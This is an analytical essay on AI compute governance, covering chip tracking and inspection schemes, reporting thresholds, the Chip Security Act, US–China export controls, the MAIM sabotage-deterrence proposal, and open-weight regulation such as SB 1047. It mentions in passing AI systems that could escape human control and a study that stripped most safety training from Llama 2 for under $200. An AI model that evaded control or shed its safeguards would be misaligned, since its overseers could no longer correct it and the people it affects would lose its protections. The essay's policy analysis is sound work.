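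Chip tracking tells officials who owns a chip and roughly where it is, but not what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry that would record each transfer of an advanced chip from the factory onwards. A location check would confirm that the chip is where its owner claims. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

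They would learn that from inspections of data centres too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to prove that each hash came from a permitted training run. The developer keeps its data and model secret, but inspectors can find out how much compute the run used and whether, for example, the training data included code for cyberattacks.

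The most intrusive proposals would limit private ownership of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes a treaty, under which the hardware itself would report its computation to an international agency.

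Shavit considers it unethical to police people's use of their own computers, and his scheme covers only specialised data-centre chips. He accepts that it would therefore miss small training runs, some of which could do serious harm.

### How many chips a threshold covers

An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and might sustain about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, in training. At that rate, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Dividing a threshold by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 100 days. The costs below use the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024.

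| Training operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $390 million | Biden's order: reporting |
| 10^24 | 290 | $3.9 million | MIRI's draft treaty: ban above this level |
| 10^23 | 29 | $390,000 | Biden's order: reporting of models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^22 | 3 | $39,000 | MIRI's draft treaty: approval and monitoring above this level |

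Only a large company or a state is likely to spend $390 million on one training run, while a great many universities and small businesses could spend $39,000. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, so a critic who objects to "compute monitoring" in general may be objecting to rules that affect a dozen firms or thousands of laboratories.

The limit of 16 chips fits the treaty's ban better than its approval rule. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach the approval rule's threshold of 10^22, so their owner could break the approval rule without using a monitored facility.

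Governments also face pressure to lower their thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a government would have to monitor groups of 290 chips instead of 29,000 to keep track of models of that ability. Faster chips would shrink the groups further.

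Whether the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient depends on the government's aim. Sastry and colleagues point out that the most capable models have been using more computation, even as older abilities have come to need less. A government that wants warning of new abilities can therefore leave the threshold high or raise it. But a government that wants to stop anyone from training a model that can help design a pathogen has to lower it every year, because the pathogen is just as dangerous when the model takes less computation to train.

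Lower thresholds also need far more inspectors, because smaller runs can use fewer chips. If one chip in 100 took part in a forbidden run and kept a record of it, inspectors would need about 230 random inspections for a 90% chance of finding one such chip. If only one in 10,000 took part, they would need about 23,000. Shavit estimated that, in a world with 10 million H100-class chips, catching runs of about 10^26 operations would take 6,000 inspections a year, and catching runs the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, would take 2.4 million. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, the larger runs would require 6 inspectors and the smaller ones 2,400. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

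Scher and colleagues want to avoid having to keep lowering the threshold, and admit that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. To reduce the need for it, they propose stopping research that reduces the computing power needed for training. Governments would enforce this by monitoring scientists, through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

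### The civil-liberties argument

The argument against compute monitoring has four premises:

1. People use computers for almost everything, so records of their computing can expose their private lives.
2. To find the few customers it cares about, a government has to make companies check many others.
3. Once the records exist, officials and hackers will use them for other purposes.
4. The monitoring will spread, a process often called mission creep. Officials can lower a threshold or stretch a definition, and cheaper training gives them a reason to.

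Sastry and colleagues, who favour some compute monitoring, accept that records of compute use can expose private information. They also warn that governments could use monitoring to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. But they would limit it to the chips in large AI data centres, which they estimate were about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022. A record that a company rented 29,000 of those chips reveals its business plans but not anyone's health or politics.

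The cloud rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 is a better example for the critics. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whether or not those customers were training AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a Washington civil-liberties group, pointed out that a company cannot identify foreign customers without also checking Americans. A driving licence does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, so companies would probably ask for a passport or a green card. Many would keep copies of these documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, in case of an audit.

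Companies would have had to keep more information about foreign customers: their names, addresses, payment details and telephone numbers, and the internet address and time of each access to the account. They would have had to keep it until two years after the account closed or was last used. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) predicted that governments would order companies to hand over this data and that hackers would try to steal it. Both predictions are reasonable for any large store of personal records.

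The wording of the rule gave critics good reason to worry about mission creep. Companies would have had to report any foreign customer whose training run could produce a large model with "potential capabilities" that could aid malicious cyber activity. The definition extended to disinformation and to tricking people into revealing passwords. The Center for Democracy & Technology said it was unclear which large models would fall outside that definition. Commerce could have narrowed it by setting technical conditions, but had not yet done so.

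Supporters reply that monitoring can be designed to limit what it reveals. Egan and Heim's checks could rely on information that cloud companies already hold for billing, such as the number and type of chips rented. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a chip might eventually send a regulator only a single bit of information, meaning "compliant" or "not compliant". Nuclear inspectors have comparable equipment that can confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design.

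Much of the technology these proposals rely on did not exist when they were written. Shavit presented his scheme as a list of unsolved problems, including that a chip cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The draft treaty would begin with inspectors on site with the chips, because the remote methods are immature.

Privacy technology also does not limit what a government can do with the power to switch chips off. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator kept renewing a digital licence. They think this might be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high, since hackers or an abusive government could use it to shut down computers that people depend on. They recommend legal protections for compute controls, including public consultation, court review and yearly reconsideration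 of thresholds. These protections are useful, but a later government can repeal them more easily than it can replace millions of chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, so in their view the treaty would create a definite danger to liberty to avoid a speculative one.

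### The reporting duty in Biden's order

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to describe their training, their security, who held the weights and the model's safety test results. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its location and computing power.

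This duty took effect, at least briefly. Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report each quarter on their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that his own 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary oversight.

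Fear of catastrophe was one reason for the reporting duty, which covered models that could escape human control, carry out powerful cyberattacks or help people make biological or nuclear weapons. But Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for keeping American industry ready to supply the military, and the Commerce Department's explanation began with the needs of defence contractors. The department wanted to know which models contractors could use and whether those models were reliable. Any harm from the reports is therefore only partly attributable to policy aimed at catastrophic risk.

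The survey went to companies, and Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 of them exceeded the thresholds. The proposed quarterly reporting requirement also applied to any individual citizen or resident, but an individual would have needed tens of thousands of chips before having to report. The main privacy risk was the exposure of trade secrets. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive", promised to treat it as confidential and asked for advice on how to store it.

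The evidence on mission creep was limited and mixed. Commerce proposed to narrow the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum internal network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. But it also reserved the right to ask companies about subjects beyond those on its list. Fifteen months was too short to show whether monitoring would have expanded or narrowed overall.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

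The identity checks, the most intrusive part of the cloud proposal, came from concern about foreign hacking, not AI catastrophe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the proposal, traces the checks to an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones, which made the hackers hard to track. Commerce asked for comments on identity checks in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

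Biden's order added that American cloud companies would have to ensure that their foreign resellers also checked identities, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. The stated reason was again foreign hackers. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reports covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 limit. A foreign company using 29,000 H100s for 100 days would not have been covered, because its cluster would have been too small.

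The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the reports on AI training conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can compel a cloud company to hand over customer records. Commerce could not override that law with a regulation, the Center said. It objected to the identity checks only on privacy grounds. Its letter does not name anyone harmed by the checks, because they were still only a proposal.

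Some critics doubted that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of stopping hackers but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Earlier commenters had told Commerce that skilled hackers would evade identity checks, in which case the burden would fall mainly on honest customers.

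Egan and Heim's proposal for frontier AI would have applied only above a high compute threshold, which would have exempted almost all of those honest customers. Commerce was already planning the broad identity checks in 2021, so they are hard to blame on catastrophe-driven policy. The added reports on AI training are easier to blame on it, since Biden introduced them in an order that was partly about catastrophic risk.

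### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act would require advanced American chips sold abroad to carry some means of checking whether they have been diverted. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Republican senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists acceptable methods, including audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed signals from a trusted server.

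The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, its supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November.

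The bill's sponsors want to stop smuggling, and in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee they talk about keeping America's advantage over China and protecting American jobs. Some safety campaigners support the bill too, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also bases its public case on smuggling and competitiveness, and says that location checks would not enable government surveillance. The campaigners may have won the bill some votes, but given the smuggling cases and existing export controls, Congress would very probably have considered it without them.

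In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If he is right, the association's public doubts about feasibility were at least exaggerated.

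The dispute over "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip, is about trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and that adding them would help hackers. Both sides had other interests, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

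A timed signal is much less powerful than a kill switch, since it reveals only a chip's rough location and cannot shut the chip down. But a chip that responds to an outside server gives hackers one more thing to attack, and a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. The buyer might also reasonably fear a later update, because American researchers have publicly discussed chips that a regulator could disable.

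The bill may also be too weak to catch determined smugglers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, points out that the House committee's version provides for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspector arrived. Inspections are also only one of the methods Commerce could choose.

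The requirement Rehman quotes applies to chips exported to, or transferred within, a foreign country. A bank in Malaysia that bought such chips might have to let an American server check where they were, though not how it used them, while an American company that bought and used the same chips at home would not have to reveal their location.

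## Whether warnings of catastrophe fed the United States–China race

The sponsors of the chip location bill want to keep America ahead of China. Some skeptics think that people who warn of AI catastrophe helped to create that attitude, in four steps:

1. Warnings describe advanced AI as a source of decisive power.
2. Officials who believe this conclude that their country must have it first.
3. Rival governments notice and speed up.
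4. Both sides cut safety measures to save time.

If warnings of catastrophe fed the race, they increased the danger they warned about. The text of some warnings does describe AI as decisive, but the other steps in the argument need further evidence, such as an official who changed course because of a warning, a Chinese decision made in response, or a safety rule dropped to save time. The existence of a race is not enough evidence, because two large powers with competing technology companies might well have raced anyway.

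### Three texts that join catastrophe to rivalry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He has roots in effective altruism, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could also destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and he concludes that "the United States must win".

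Aschenbrenner also makes a safety argument for racing. He expects progress to become very fast once AI automates AI research, and thinks the leading country may need to pause for about six months during that period to make sure the systems are under control. A country two years ahead could pause and still lead by 18 months, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", since each side would be too tempted to break it.

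This reasoning assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. If an American sprint gained six months but provoked a Chinese sprint that gained eight, America's lead would shrink by two months. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will make an all-out effort anyway once its leaders see what AI can do. But he was writing about what would happen "if and when" they did, not about a Chinese sprint already under way.

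In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) asks Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and to give the project top priority for supplies. The key findings give economic and military reasons and do not mention extinction. They describe heavy Chinese investment in AI but do not state that China is trying to build AGI, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards it.

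There is little evidence that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner, whose essay had appeared five months earlier. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter had a "gut instinct" that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essay had been a significant moment. The commission's chapter drew on a hearing from February 2024, before the essay came out, although the commissioners could have added the AGI proposal later. The combined argument did reach military readers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would both win the AGI race and avert existential risk.

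*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the third text, opposes the commission's plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest. But they expect an American Manhattan Project to provoke a Chinese attack on the project, because satellites could easily find the site and Chinese leaders would not wait to see whether it succeeded.

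### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence either controls it, and can dominate its rivals, or loses control of it, and endangers everyone.
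2. Its rivals cannot accept either outcome, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.
3. They can do so, because data centres are easy to spy on, hack or bomb. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Each state therefore expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and does not make one.

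The sabotage would start with spies reading a laboratory's messages, followed by hackers secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, a government could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each of these acts means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They think this standoff already exists, and that it would give governments time to develop better ways of checking what other countries are doing.

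A training run is harder to identify than a nuclear launch, because a government would have to judge from outside whether a data center was running a chatbot or creating a superintelligence. If it guessed wrong, it might miss the project it feared or start a conflict over an ordinary product. Inspections would help, but the paper acknowledges that the AI inspectors it suggests, which would check a site without revealing its secrets, are speculative.

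*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that racing governments would neglect safety. It suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that. The paper's claim is a forecast of how officials would reason, not a record of a decision.

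The paper might encourage a race even though its authors oppose one. A general who believed superintelligence would be decisive but doubted that anyone could sabotage an American project would have a reason to start building.

Other safety authors reject racing outright. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Aguirre propose treaties instead. They fear superintelligence at least as much as Aschenbrenner does, but disagree with him about whether a treaty could hold. Hendrycks and his co-authors share Aschenbrenner's doubts about voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid and nobody could yet verify compliance. Fear of catastrophe can therefore lead to a race, a treaty or a standoff, depending on what people believe about the other side.

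### Race language before 2023

Both governments talked about leadership in AI well before the warnings of 2023. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. In 2021 an American national security commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared to compete. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared and more than seven months before the extinction statement.

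Despite these dates, the people who warn of catastrophe may bear some responsibility, since some had been writing about superintelligence for years. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls, came from a research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. But the 2017 plan was mostly industrial policy, and American officials had military reasons to restrict chips.

The controls also explain China's reaction better than the warnings do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance.

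In 2025, opponents of safety rules cited the race as a reason to reject them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that rejected even mandatory tests for weapons-related abilities, arguing that they would slow innovation and let China win. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The officials who did most to remove AI safety rules did not share the fear behind those rules. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Trump later called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. They may have absorbed the warnings' claim that AI is powerful while ignoring the danger, but they could have got that idea from AI companies' sales pitches. To show that the warnings caused the removal of safety rules, a critic would need evidence that the warnings persuaded these officials to race China.

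### Chip export controls

Controls on chips are the main way in which the United States has tried to slow China's AI development. Their stated reasons have changed less than the controls themselves:

| Date | Decision | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses |
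| January 2025 | Issue the "diffusion rule", which limited chip exports to most of the world | National security, including the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| May 2025 | Announce the repeal of the diffusion rule | Burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue | Trade, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
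| December 2025 | Allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share | American jobs and manufacturing |
| November 2026 | Restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies | Preventing evasion of existing controls |

The diffusion rule was the measure most plausibly driven in part by warnings of catastrophe. It exempted close allies from most limits, kept the ban on sales to adversaries, and capped the computing power that most other countries could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Any harm it did was probably small, because the Commerce Department announced its repeal two days before most companies had to comply. Foreign buyers may still have delayed orders or chosen other suppliers while they waited.

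Safety campaigners have their own reasons to support export controls. Aschenbrenner wants a long American lead to leave time for safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips to enriched uranium and want licences that record where each chip goes, mainly to keep AI weapons from terrorists and small hostile states. American controls focus instead on China, which the deterrence scheme treats as a rational rival. The two aims overlap in practice, since inspectors tracking chips to stop smuggling to China could also notice a shipment to a terrorist group.

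The sales to China are hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings persuaded Washington that AI was a decisive weapon. A government that believed this would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the chips to build it in return for a quarter of the revenue. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. Supporters of the sales also appealed to the race with China, arguing that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be slower to develop alternatives.

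In November 2026, Washington tightened its controls again with a rule requiring foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify the people or firms using their chips. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of smuggling face extra licensing requirements, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security and evasion as the reasons and does not mention catastrophe.

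Chinese commentators say that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times (2026) reports. There is some evidence for this in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. So it is plausible that rivals respond to American policy. But the controls they are responding to had a military purpose from the start, and Washington would very probably have imposed them without any warnings of extinction.

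### The April 2026 memo on copying models

Chip controls do not stop a company from learning from an American model. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Companies often do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, and OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress.

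On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, accused companies, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. His memo promised to help American companies detect copying and to look for ways to punish it, according to Connecticut Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memo the first major US response to American companies' complaints. The Chinese embassy objected to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies.

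A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which would be a safety reason to prevent copying. The administration mainly complained that foreign companies were exploiting American expertise. Representative Bill Huizenga cited both economic theft and the "transformative cyber capabilities" of American models when he promoted a bill to punish offenders. His House committee backed the bill unanimously that week.

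The memo came in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos, and concern about dangerous models may have made officials more receptive to AI companies' complaints. But the companies had a commercial interest in stopping cheap imitations, and they would have complained even if the models were harmless. A crackdown may be hard to carry out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

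Officials have also considered restricting Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, but they left open models out of the voluntary testing framework. Chan thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating the market than about Chinese competition. A government determined to win a race at any cost would be unlikely to have that priority.

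### The talks of 2026

Fear of AI has also given the two governments something to discuss. China and the United States both signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. The commission published its call for a Manhattan Project three days later.

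Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) lists the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions caused by competition over them as the planned agenda, so the fear of catastrophe and the rivalry were both reasons to talk.

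Beijing also wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). Some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

The September summit in Washington produced more specific commitments. *Xi-Trump Talks* (Pandey, 2026) gives each government's account. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", its name for AI, and a communication channel for related incidents. China's foreign ministry said the dialogue would cover both risks and benefits, and scheduled another exchange for November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

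Commercial rivalry alone can't easily explain an incident channel, which is useful only if officials think that an AI system might do something dangerous or that one side might mistake an accident for an attack. The channel is evidence that fear of AI can reduce the danger of a race as well as add to it, although it does not limit what either country may build.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the restrictions on remote access to chips. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the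 best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This is close to the reasoning skeptics describe, since he gave a danger from AI as a reason to stay ahead, although he was talking about present cyberattacks, not extinction.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. Bessent's wording covers "major" military action. Until the two governments define that term, each can decide for itself whether it includes a drone swarm or a cyberattack on a power station.

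## Effects on open-weight models and academic research

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so an American restriction on Chinese AI can easily become a restriction on open models. American developers had feared for their own open releases since 2024, when California considered SB 1047. University researchers had reason to share that fear, because few universities can afford to train a large model and many of their researchers study or modify models that companies publish.

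A company that keeps its weights private can respond to misuse by closing the user's account, adding a filter or switching off its servers. If it has published the weights, it can remove the download page, but other people's copies keep working, and their owners can strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

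Some legal duties are therefore much harder for open-weight developers to meet than for others. Open-weight developers cannot shut down copies they do not hold, or control versions that other people make. If the law holds them responsible for later misuse, the only sure way to limit their liability is not to release the model. Other duties, such as testing a model before release and publishing a safety framework, are no harder for an open developer than for a closed one.

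### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model's release adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Suppose 2 in 100 attempts at some cyberattack succeed with existing tools, and 3 in 100 would succeed with help from a new open model. The marginal risk is then one extra success per 100 attempts. In a 2024 paper, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open models and concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish it for most kinds of misuse.

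The US government reached a similar conclusion that July. In his 2023 order, Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, whether to restrict open weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended monitoring the risks, but it did not rule out restrictions later.

The test's weakness is that its result depends on the baseline. If regulators compare each release only with the one before, ten releases that each add half a percentage point to an attacker's success rate will all look harmless, although together they raise it from 2% to 7%. Foreign releases also change the baseline. Once a Chinese laboratory has published a model, an American company adds little danger by publishing a similar one, so a law that stops the American release prevents little harm.

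### SB 1047 and its critics

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Before release, it had to take "reasonable care" to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Derivatives included exact copies and versions that other people had spent $10 million or less to fine-tune (train further).

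Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would "shackle open-source development" and cripple academic research. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to delete. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that making developers liable for what others built with their models would stop open releases and hurt both start-ups and academic research.

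All three had commercial as well as academic ties. LeCun's employer published the Llama models, Ng invested in AI start-ups, and Li had recently founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that he had already amended it to address the shutdown problem. Under the amendment, a full shutdown covered only training and the copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so Meta would not have had to switch off a copy on a Stanford server. Li's objection to the shutdown clause applied more to the first draft than to the version legislators were considering when she wrote.

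Wiener's answer on derivatives was less convincing. The $10 million limit protected developers from responsibility for expensive modifications, but Lermen's team had needed less than $200 for theirs. A developer would still have had to consider what a stranger could do with a cheaply altered copy. The bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is a form of marginal-risk test. A court might have accepted careful testing as sufficient. But no court had applied the standard to open weights, and a company's lawyers might have advised against being the first to test it.

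SB 1047 would have imposed almost no direct duties on universities, because none was spending $100 million on a training run. The predicted harm to them was that companies would stop publishing model weights. Newsom vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested, although Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest American open-weight model, while the bill was pending. By Meta's figures, training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered that model but might have covered a successor.

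### The laws that passed

Later state bills dropped the provisions that had most alarmed open-weight developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the bills' focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, and notes that they left out that bill's liability for developers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says industry lobbying weakened SB 53. The laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted are mainly disclosure laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and none requires a developer to shut down copies of a model held by others.

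Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its cybersecurity only for unreleased weights, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The developer has to guard those weights against theft, but it can still choose to publish them.

New York came closer to restricting open releases. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The governor's amendments then brought it close to California's disclosure law. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research.

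California's law spares universities mostly because the models they train are too small to be covered. The revenue test in the state laws only determines which frontier developers count as "large", so a university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would still have to provide a transparency report and incident reports. If the cost of such a run fell to a tenth of the $390 million estimated at 2024 prices, a national consortium of universities might be able to afford one, and New York's exemption would become more useful. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which would help universities if the state paid for it.

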